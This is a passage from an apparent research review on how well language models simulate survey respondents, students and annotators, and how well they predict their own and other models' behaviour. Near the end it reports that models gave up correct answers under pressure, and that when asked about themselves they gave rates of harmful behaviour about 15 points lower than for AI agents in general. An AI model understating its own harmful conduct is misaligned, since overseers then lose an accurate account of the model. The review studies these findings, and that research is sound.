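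The researchers then had the model write down arguments that might follow from each of the man's characteristics before it answered. One was that boys benefit more from university because of what society expects. This supported the man's actual answer, but the model still predicted that he would disagree. On half of the questions, the models' arguments supported the same side whatever the person's background. For example, they always favoured the government's right to keep people under video surveillance in public places. A model that understood the people should be able to give the reasons on both sides and tell who finds them convincing.

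In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models increasingly detailed profiles, drawn from as many as 200 facts about each person. The models' predictions became more accurate with more detail, but each addition helped less than the last. A fifth of the facts contained about half of the useful information, so a few well-chosen facts could help more than a long profile. Accurate predictions from detailed profiles would show that a model can use one answer to predict another, although a statistical model with the same facts can often do that too.

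A model that gets the totals right may still not produce believable people. Suppose half of a town's residents support both a new road and a new bridge, and the other half support neither. A simulation in which half support only the road and half support only the bridge would get both totals right, but none of its simulated residents would have the same views as a real one.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem on 100 questions from each of two American samples. For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar answers and measured the distance between their answers. They compared these distances with those between real people and their nearest real neighbours, focusing on the people who were hardest to match. If the ratio of the two distances is 1, the simulation covers the population as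 well as another sample of real people would.

Six language models had ratios of 1.20 to 1.28 on the World Values Survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on an election survey. Kumagae and Kaneko got lower ratios, 1.16 and 1.25, by drawing each answer independently from the real totals, which ignores all connections between a person's opinions. A statistical model that also reproduced which pairs of answers tend to go together scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both methods were fitted to the same people they were tested on, so their scores are reference points more than a fair comparison. Some language models produced too many typical people, while others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real participant. Both failures matter for understanding because knowing why people hold an opinion usually involves knowing which other opinions go with it.

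### Better on individuals, worse on the group

Predicting individuals more accurately can make the predicted total for the group less accurate. If 70 of 100 people say yes, predicting yes for everyone gets 70 people right but overestimates the number of yes answers by 30. Predicting yes for 70 people chosen at random, and no for the rest, gets the total exactly right but only about 58 individuals right. Wang and colleagues found that richer profiles sometimes improved predictions of individuals but made the predicted distribution of the group's answers less accurate.

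Changing the wording of a prompt can do the same. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions, one on whether vaccines are safe and one on how much confidence they had in the federal government's oversight of Covid-19 vaccine safety. The six prompts gave the same facts about each person but varied where party identification appeared and whether the style was casual or that of a formal survey record.

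Huang and Lee measured how well predictions matched each person's answers using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Putting party first in the formal style raised kappa on the oversight question by 0.07 to 0.18 across the three models, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal style alone raised kappa by 0.08, but the distance between the predicted and real distributions grew slightly, from 0.37 to 0.41 steps on a three-point scale.

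This conflict was the exception, as 15 of the 17 clear changes in how well the models matched the group were improvements. The other two were both for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the oversight question. Kappa can also rise when predictions become more spread out, so a higher kappa did not always mean smaller errors. The study covered two questions and 340 people, which is enough to show that researchers need to check both levels, but not to estimate how often the levels conflict.

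The models also made different mistakes about the same people. Of the respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. None of the three models predicted a neutral answer for more than 5% of respondents. Huang and Lee suggest that many people choose the neutral option because they have no opinion, while the models infer a position from every profile.

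Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions were off by an average of 1.6 steps on the five-point vaccine safety scale for Republicans, compared with 0.6 for Democrats. Republicans were in fact more sceptical than Democrats. But so few people disagreed that vaccines are safe that the model must have been wrong about most of the people it predicted would be sceptical.

### Exaggerated and missing differences between groups

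*When Synthetic Users Fail* measured this kind of exaggeration by calculating how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. In the most extreme case, a question about confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans but up to 67% among simulated ones. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups that spanned the most liberal to the most conservative.

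A model can get such a high figure without exaggerating the difference between the groups. Suppose liberals average 5 on a 10-point scale and conservatives average 6, with wide variation in both groups. A model that gives every liberal a 5 and every conservative a 6 gets the averages right, but political views explain all of the variation in its answers. Bisbee and colleagues warned about this lack of variety.

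Both problems occurred in the benchmark. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times its real size on the American survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the answers of people with different education levels differed by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 points in the simulation. A company using the simulation to find the group with the strongest views would have picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

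These errors are strong evidence that the models don't understand the people whose answers they predict. A model that understood why conservatives trust or distrust banks would also have information about why they disagree with one another. But a prompt that lists someone's politics may lead the model to give politics too much weight, so some of the exaggeration could come from how researchers ask the question.

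In the study of 90 societies, models made the opposite error, predicting differences less than half their real size. This is possibly because people constantly write about how liberals and conservatives differ, but rarely about how Algerians and Saudis feel about reading a newspaper in public. Models would then exaggerate the differences people talk about and miss many others. However, models predicted answers for people with particular profiles in one study and national averages in the other, so the difference in subject may not fully explain the opposite errors.

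Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found that when a language model simulated participants in the European Social Survey, its answers largely reflected assumptions about their country. Depending on the format of the answer options, the model ranked countries in the right order or in reverse. A regional average calculated from survey data predicted the countries' averages better than the model did, and the model predicted almost none of the differences between individuals.

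### Newer models and extra training

Nearly all the models in these studies now have successors, including GPT-4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top model on SimBench, came out in early 2025. Of the studies discussed here, only Vivalt's used the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and it did not simulate survey participants. The newest models may do better on surveys than these results suggest.

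Predictions show some signs of improving. Larger models scored higher on SimBench, and on the 21 most recent economics papers, mean squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. But most of that improvement had already come with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose errors were about 0.023.

On surveys, greater capability has helped less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4 underestimated the differences between societies slightly more than GPT-5. Kumagae and Kaneko found that stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could come close to or beat the method that draws each answer independently, but none beat the statistical model that keeps related answers together. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced many simulated answers from one long prompt instead of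 one answer at a time. This was quicker and at least as accurate, but the simulated people still differed meaningfully from the real ones.

Having a model reason before it answers has not reliably helped either. It made no meaningful difference on SimBench, and Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models. In *Beyond Averages*, which used an unpublished 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles, more explicit reasoning made the models' answers match the distribution of people's choices less closely. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the simulated people too rational, since real people often answer by rule of thumb. Still, Kumagae and Kaneko got better results from some models by increasing their reasoning effort.

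Fine-tuning on real survey answers brings larger gains. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model matched people's answer distributions 36% better on studies it had not seen. The choice of training matters, though. On SimBench, a version of Llama fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments scored 8.5, while the ordinary post-trained version of a similar model scored 16.6.

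Some of the gain from fine-tuning may only reproduce the training answers. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested this by fine-tuning models on a small sample of real answers and also using the sample itself as a forecast of the full survey. Across five surveys, the sample's average error was 0.135 steps. Models prompted without fine-tuning had errors of about 0.8 to 0.95 steps, and models fine-tuned with a standard method had errors of 0.12 to 0.14. Standard fine-tuning therefore made the models far more accurate, but hardly more accurate than the sample they were trained on.

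Huang and colleagues did better by training models on how answers differ between groups. They reasoned that a model may correctly predict that younger people like sports cars more than older people do, even if it can't predict how many people like them. Their method combined evidence of these differences from many groups, and the error fell to between 0.10 and 0.11 steps. Researchers could then match the accuracy of an ordinary sample with 53–69% fewer real answers.

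The method also worked on questions and populations that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning data, where it cut the largest model's error by more than a third compared with plain prompting. The model must have learned something more general about how groups differ, because it couldn't have improved that much by copying its fine-tuning answers. However, the questions came from the World Values Survey, which is public, so the original training data may have included some of its results.

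## Can a model predict mistakes it would not make itself?

Most of the survey questions in those studies asked for opinions, so no answer could be wrong. Exam questions do have right answers, and today's models usually give them. A model predicting how students will answer an exam question therefore has to estimate how many will miss something it easily gets right, and which wrong answers they will give.

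### Why people give different answers

People may disagree because some are wrong, the wording is ambiguous, they value different things or some weren't paying attention. Someone who thinks a higher flame makes boiling water hotter is wrong, and could find that out with a thermometer. If a pollster asks whether the town pool is "close to the school", people who all know the distance may still disagree, because some take "close" to mean a short walk and others a short drive. Replacing "close" with a distance in metres would settle that. People could also agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the pool should open on Sundays, because that depends partly on how they value a day of rest. Someone who ticked the wrong box by accident would probably answer differently if asked again.

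A 60/40 split could come from any of these causes, and a forecaster who understands the people should know which is at work.

Predicting errors is a stricter test than predicting opinions. For a question about Sunday opening, it may be enough to know which kinds of people hold which view. For a new exam question, a forecaster needs to know the right answer, which well-informed students will choose, and what will lead the others to a wrong one. A forecaster who relied on self-projection would go wrong, as the physics teacher did. The test is only this strict if the forecaster hasn't already seen how people answer.

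### A question with a popular wrong answer

In 1996, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American national test, showed fourth-graders a bar graph of a class's votes for different types of music. Boys' and girls' votes had separate bars, so pupils had to add the two bars for each type to find the class favourite. For example, a type with 7 votes from girls and 6 from boys would beat one with 9 and 2, even though the 9 makes the longest bar. According to the official report, *Student Work and Teacher Practices in Mathematics*, 59% of pupils answered correctly and 36% chose country music. The report suggests that the pupils who chose country music may have just picked the longest bar.

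Suppose a statistician and a tutor both correctly predict that 59% of children will answer a question about a bar graph correctly. The statistician knows only how difficult the question is, so he predicts that the other 41% will split equally among the three wrong answers. The tutor has watched children read graphs and expects everyone who gets it wrong to pick the longest bar.

| Answer | Pupils | Statistician's forecast | Tutor's forecast |
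|---|---|---|---|
| The correct type | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Country music | 36% | 14% | 41% |
| Anything else, or no answer | 5% | 27% | 0% |

The statistician's forecast is off by 22 points in total variation, and the tutor's by 5. An evaluator who scored only the percentage of correct answers would rate them equally.

The tutor and the statistician would also disagree if the graph were redrawn so that the correct type had the longest bar. The tutor would expect nearly every pupil to answer correctly, including those who never added anything, while the statistician would have no particular reason to change the forecast.

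Knowing about a misconception doesn't always tell a forecaster how common it will be. *Fractions Task 1*, an exercise for teachers, gives results from 13-year-olds who had to estimate 12/13 + 7/8 without pencil and paper. Both fractions are close to 1, so the answer is about 2. 24% chose 2, 28% chose 19, the sum of the top numbers, and 27% chose 21, the sum of the bottom ones. 7% chose 1, and 14% said they didn't know. A forecaster who knew that children often treat a fraction as two separate whole numbers could have predicted that 19 and 21 would be popular. But *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions* found that this kind of mistake fell from 62% in fourth grade to 22% in sixth grade when pupils added or subtracted fractions with different denominators. A forecaster relying on those figures would have expected far fewer than 55% of 13-year-olds to choose 19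 or 21.

### Disagreement among annotators

Much of the research on predicting disagreement uses annotators, people who label texts for researchers. ChaosNLI, one collection of their labels, has 100 for each item. The Learning with Disagreements competitions, which began in 2021, scored systems on predicting both the majority label and how annotators split between labels.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether reasoning helps models predict how annotators will disagree. They compared ordinary chat models that answered at once, the same models writing out their reasoning first, and reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model was given the annotators'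 instructions and predicted what share of annotators would call a post hateful, find a certain kind of emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot answer to another. The study covered 60 set-ups in total, including two ways of getting a forecast from the model, each with and without five solved examples.

On randomly chosen texts, the models were only moderately good at telling which ones would divide people. Without examples, the average correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was about 0.37 for hate speech and 0.11 for ambiguous emotions. The researchers also chose 200 texts from each dataset on which at least a third of annotators had disagreed with the majority. Averaged over the five datasets and all model sizes, the forecasts for these texts missed the true share by this many percentage points:

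| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, answering at once | 26 | 24 |
| Chat model, reasoning first | 21 | 24 |
| Reasoning model | 25 | 26 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that writing out the reasoning helps chat models, but that the training that produces reasoning models makes them worse at predicting strong disagreement. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped. When both kinds of model reason before answering, the reasoning models do worse on average, which supports the conclusion about training. When the chat models answer immediately, the reasoning models do slightly better than the chat models without examples and slightly worse with examples.

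All of these forecasts were poor. Since the minority's share was always between a third and a half, a forecaster who said 50% every time would have missed by at most 17 points. But 50% would be a bad forecast for most texts, and nobody told the models that these were the most divisive ones.

To find out why the reasoning models did worse, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its chat model gave different forecasts. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the instructions and assumed that all annotators would apply them the same way, while the chat model's response took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with a single right answer might encourage that assumption, but 40 cases are too few to be sure.

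Ni and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes most disagreement among annotators to causes such as ambiguity and context, and less of it to carelessness. But the labels don't record why any particular annotator disagreed, and there may be no correct answer about whether a post is hateful. Exams are a better test of whether a model can predict errors.

### Which questions do students find hard?

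Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of more than 4,000 questions from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, an American college admission test. They gave the models the correct answers, so a model could not fail merely because it didn't know the answer. They compared the ratings with how hard real students had found the questions, using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the questions by difficulty.

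The average correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT maths. GPT-4.1 did best overall, with 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 scored 0.34. Strong models also agreed more with one another than with the students, so averaging several models' ratings could correct only some of their mistakes. Li and colleagues give no comparable figure for teachers, who may also find this hard.

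Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 maths questions from NAEP. When they asked models directly what percentage of students would answer correctly, the correlations between the predicted and real percentages were close to zero (−0.14 to 0.14). GPT-4o's correlation was no higher than 0.15. In Li and colleagues' study, however, its difficulty ratings for SAT maths questions had a correlation of 0.55 with the real difficulty. The two studies used different questions and instructions, so neither figure is a general measure of how well GPT-4o judges difficulty.

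Simulating a class worked much better. Acquaye and colleagues had each model answer every question as up to 300 students at four levels of ability, then counted the correct answers. The correlations rose to between 0.40 and 0.78, and combining three of Google's Gemma models raised them to between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the grade. Those three were among the best performers on the same questions, so the combined result probably overstates slightly how well the method works.

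Models that were worse at maths often simulated classes better. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the questions, and its simulated classes correlated with real ones at 0.61 to 0.74. Qwen2.5 32B solved 93%, but its correlations were only 0.51 to 0.62. This suggests that the weaker models' simulations partly reflected which questions were hard for the models themselves. Such self-projection would be useful to test designers, but it would be poor evidence that a model understands mistakes it wouldn't make. Being worse at maths wasn't enough to make a model simulate classes well, since Llama 3 8B solved 81% of the questions and had correlations of only about 0.43.

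The simulated classes were also poor at predicting which wrong answers students would choose. Their most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31–47% of questions, depending on the model. Acquaye and colleagues put chance at 20–25%, but that includes the correct answer as a possible choice. A random pick from three wrong answers would match a third of the time, so the worst models did no better than chance. Like the statistician, the simulations could roughly estimate how many students would fail without predicting their specific answers.

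The mistakes models actually make are more like students' mistakes. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave models of different sizes 3,202 questions with four options each. When a model chose a wrong letter, it was the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time. The rate fell to 39–44% when the researchers instead calculated how likely the model was to write each answer without seeing the others. Models and students evidently tend to choose some of the same wrong answers, but a model that makes a mistake itself is not predicting that students will make it.

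### The curse of knowledge

People find it hard to ignore what they know when judging what others know, a difficulty psychologists and economists call the curse of knowledge. In a 1990 experiment, Elizabeth Newton, a psychology student at Stanford University, had people tap out the rhythms of famous songs on a table. The tappers expected listeners to recognize about half of the songs, but the listeners recognized only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

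The models in Li and colleagues' study made a similar error, rating questions as easier than students found them. Their own performance was a poor guide to what students would find hard. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

Telling a model to answer as a weak student doesn't remove its knowledge. In the same study, this instruction usually changed models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT maths fell from 92.4% to 91.4%.

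Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, found the same with reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The half of the pupils used for comparison answered 69% of questions correctly. Six models were told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", and scored 96–99%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

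Balog and Bakken could match the pupils' average score by randomly changing the model's correct answers to wrong ones, but the simulation then gave almost no information about which questions were hard. They also had the model note four facts from the text and answer from those alone. This brought the average to within 3 to 13 points of the pupils', but the correlation with the difficulty of each question was only 0.22 to 0.38. The correlation between two halves of the real pupils was 0.90, and even random guessing reached 0.41, probably because guessing works better on true-or-false questions than on those with several boxes to tick, which pupils also found harder. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as having the model choose the important ones. Limiting the model to four facts made it fail more often but did not make it better at predicting how children misread.

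Other researchers try to change the information or training the model is given. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) removes knowledge from the model, because models told to act as novices tend to drift back towards expert answers. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation is valid only if its designers state explicitly what the student knows and how the student learns. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions alone worked poorly in maths tutoring conversations, and training on real students' messages worked much better, though still not well.

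A model that plays a novice badly may still know what novices don't know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 480 fictional scenes that each contained a fact hidden from one character. Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, to account for lucky guesses. Eleven models with publicly available weights had characters use things they couldn't have heard or understood, at rates about 70 percentage points above guessing. Most of these models could correctly state what the character perceived, but they often failed to act on it. This differs from the mistake of Newton's tappers, who misjudged what the listeners knew.

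Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, although some of them did when the scene was presented differently. Giving a model only what the character could observe prevented the mistake. This is harder to do when the model is predicting a maths student's answers, because the knowledge that must be hidden is in the model rather than in the prompt.

### Predicting a student without playing one

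If a model can know what a student would do without being able to imitate the student, evaluators should ask it for a prediction. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HACHIMI-II* that a model has to suppress its knowledge to act as a weak student, but uses that knowledge when it predicts the student's mistake. Their system summarizes a student's record, predicts whether and how the student will get the next question wrong, and turns the prediction into rules for writing the answer.

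In one example, a student is asked for the average speed of a third-grader who walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The journey takes 30 minutes one way and 20 the other, so the average speed is 600/50, or 12 metres per minute. The student had answered 80% of earlier questions correctly but only 43% of word problems. The system predicted that the student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. Three versions of the same model, each told to play a student, all gave the correct answer of 12. The real student got the question wrong, but the records don't include the student's answer.

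Jiang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of exam answers and measured how often it got a question right when the student did and wrong when the student did. The last column of this table shows a simple baseline, which predicts that every answer will be right if most were right, or wrong if most were wrong.

| Questions | Students' correct answers | Best role-play match | HACHIMI-II match | Baseline match |
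|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese third-grade maths | 83% | 53% | 75% | 83% |
| Eedi maths questions | 57% | 52% | 61% | 57% |
| Brazilian school-leaving science exam | 39% | 48% | 63% | 61% |

HACHIMI-II easily beat role-play but was only slightly better than the baseline on two sets and worse on the third. It was better at telling strong students from weak ones, with correlations of about 0.7 between their real and simulated scores. However, it had seen the students' earlier results, which would help any forecaster do this.

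The tutoring conversations provide stronger evidence because they record what students wrote. One student expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, forgetting to multiply the 4. HACHIMI-II predicted this mistake, while four role-play versions of the same model gave the correct 3n − 12. The model therefore predicted a mistake that it didn't make when answering as a student. However, this mistake is so common in school algebra that the model could have learned it from teaching materials.

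In two collections of conversations, HACHIMI-II reproduced 32% and 57% of students' errors, while the best role-play versions reproduced 17% and 11%. GPT-5.4 judged whether the errors matched in kind of knowledge, stage of the solution and cause. But HACHIMI-II also predicted many mistakes that students didn't make. In the second collection, only about a quarter of the errors it predicted matched a real one.

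## Can models predict what other models, or they themselves, will answer?

HACHIMI-II could use only the answers a student had already given. A language model is easier to study because an evaluator can ask it the same question many times. The evaluator can also ask the model to predict its own answers, to test whether it can identify its own limits.

Suppose model A forecasts which of 100 quiz questions it will get right, and 85 of the forecasts are correct. If model B forecasts A's results and also gets 85, A's score doesn't establish self-knowledge, because both sets of forecasts may reflect only that questions about obscure rivers are harder than questions about famous ones. If B gets only 75, A may have information about itself that B lacks, or A may be the better forecaster. The evaluator can check by having both models forecast B's results too. If each model forecasts its own results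 better than the other does, a difference in general forecasting skill can't explain both results.

The cross-prediction design compares how accurately models A and B predict A's answers. For a fair comparison, B needs to be given many of A's past answers. Otherwise, A could be more accurate only because B has no information about it.

### An advantage after training

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model had to predict the second character it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

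At first, the models predicted answers about as well as a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same kind of examples of that model's behaviour. They tested all the models on new sets of questions.

| Model whose answers were forecast | Correct forecasts by the model itself | Correct forecasts by the other model |
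|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More examples did not close the gap, as the accuracy of GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its forecasts then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

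Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the tone of a film review, since they can't compose a whole story before giving a one-word reply. The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared when the question was whether Llama would change its answer after someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

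A model can predict its own answers by self-simulation, which means running the process that produces them. This is a modest kind of self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that a model simulating itself has access to something an outsider lacks, but they point out that it doesn't need any representation of its own states. If a model runs the same process when asked about another model, it is self-projecting, so it could predict its own answers well but other models' answers badly.

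### The objection from similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. A model may predict its own answers best simply because no other model is as similar to it. A stricter test would compare it with a nearly identical model.

Song and colleagues tested whether models have special access to themselves, using 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They took pairs of slightly different sentences, such as one grammatical and one ungrammatical, and measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. With special access, a model's stated judgements should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a model that differed only in its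 starting numbers, but they didn't. The more alike two models were, the better one's judgements matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that.

This changes what Binder and colleagues' result means but doesn't refute it, because Song and colleagues tested a different ability in models that had no training in self-prediction. A twin of Llama might have predicted Llama's answers as well as Llama did, in which case the knowledge would not be private. It would still be more than general knowledge of how AI models behave, because GPT-4o had that too and did much worse.

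Without special training, some models also predict their own answers better than other models do. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks on which models' outputs differ widely, such as predicting a particular word of their answer or their choice in an ethical dilemma. Models' advantage in predicting themselves was statistically significant (p = 0.021). However, the other models were not trained on the target's answers, and the study did not control for similarity between models, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

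Another kind of experiment avoids the problem by changing a model's internal state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues tried a variant on four open models and found that the models often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. Those models may have detected something unusual without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models this way.

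### Forecasting whether an answer will be right

The most relevant test of whether a model knows its own limits is whether it can predict if its answers will be correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's successes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When shown only the question, Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well as either model. The tie alone is therefore weak evidence that models have no advantage in predicting themselves, but the researchers found similar results with other models and without training.

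When the forecasters could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Qwen knows more of the exam's answers, so it can more often tell that an answer is wrong. In this version of the task, a good forecast mostly reflects understanding of the subject.

Learning from past results helped a model judge answers more than being the model that gave them. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the records of eight models and had it judge whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct. It was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 79.2% when they trained it only on that Llama model's record. Other models' successes and failures evidently help show which questions and answers to distrust, and any forecaster could learn from them.

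### Forecasting conduct

Blandfort and Pawar's study of nine behavioural tests also included forecasts made without consulting the model being predicted. In one test, the researchers measured how often Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct answers under pressure in different school and university subjects. Across subjects, the other models' average behaviour correlated with Llama's at 0.37, while Llama's own forecast, made after seeing the exact questions, correlated at 0.20. Over all nine tests and all the models, the figures were 0.53 for the other models' average and 0.24 for self-forecasts.

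This comparison favours the outsiders, because they supplied measured behaviour while the model had to guess. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, testing whether each model's guesses about itself fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the guesses were barely specific to that model.

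A model can only show self-knowledge where it differs from other models. When the researchers measured which subjects models were good at, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. In tests of whether models followed a company's rules while serving customers, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, but the models still forecast their own results poorly. However, they saw only the start of each conversation, and anyone would find it difficult to forecast a long exchange from its opening.

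The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than they gave for AI agents in general. Training them on their own records improved some forecasts but also changed their behaviour, so a model could accurately describe how it behaved before the training rather than how it behaved now.

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that would reconcile their results with those of Binder and colleagues. When a model predicts the next word of its answer, it can partly carry out the computation that word depends on. How often the model gives in to pressure is a rate across hundreds of conversations, and the model cannot read that rate off any single computation.

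Predicting what would change an answer is a harder test of whether a model knows why it gave that answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built such tests from mistakes that models made on real users' requests. In 26 of 30 attempts, for instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The misleading names had caused the error, so a model that understood its mistake should have been able to predict that renaming the inputs would help.

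Training improved models' forecasts of such changes, including changes in kinds of cases they hadn't trained on. But other models trained on the target model's results forecast those changes as well as the target did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself. A stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although in one pairing of other models, self-forecasts were better on one task.

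### Stronger models are easier to predict

How well an outsider can predict a model's answers also depends on how consistent that model is. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked about each case in 16 ways, sometimes for a probability and sometimes for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

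Several of the decisions were the same choice in different words. A doctor might order a test whenever the chance of disease is above one in three, or treat missing a case as twice as bad as a needless test, or accept a bet that pays two to one if the patient is ill. Someone who cares only about the expected result should give the same answer to all three. Weaker models often gave different answers. Many, for example, needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet. The strongest models were nearly consistent.

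Smolin and Wilder then used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for each case, representing the model's estimate of how likely the disease or other outcome was, and predicted its remaining answers from that number. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were less predictable.

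The forecaster here was a statistical formula that contained no information about kidneys or werewolves. An outsider that can see a capable model's other answers about the same case can forecast the next one without understanding the subject or the model. A model can also be predictable but inaccurate, for example if it consistently overestimates the risk of disease.

Even a consistent model is hard to forecast if it reasons before answering. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate chains of reasoning about the same case and state a probability after each. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which chain of reasoning the model wrote. No forecaster, including the model itself, can predict which chain it will write, and this limits how accurate a forecast of a single attempt can be.

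### When models make the same mistakes

Self-projection works better among language models than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one public collection of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another collection, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

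Later studies found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that the average correlation between the errors of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. When Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, all of them failed on the same 17. A few of those problems may have faulty answer keys, but 17 is still more than twice the number implied by the correlations between pairs of models.

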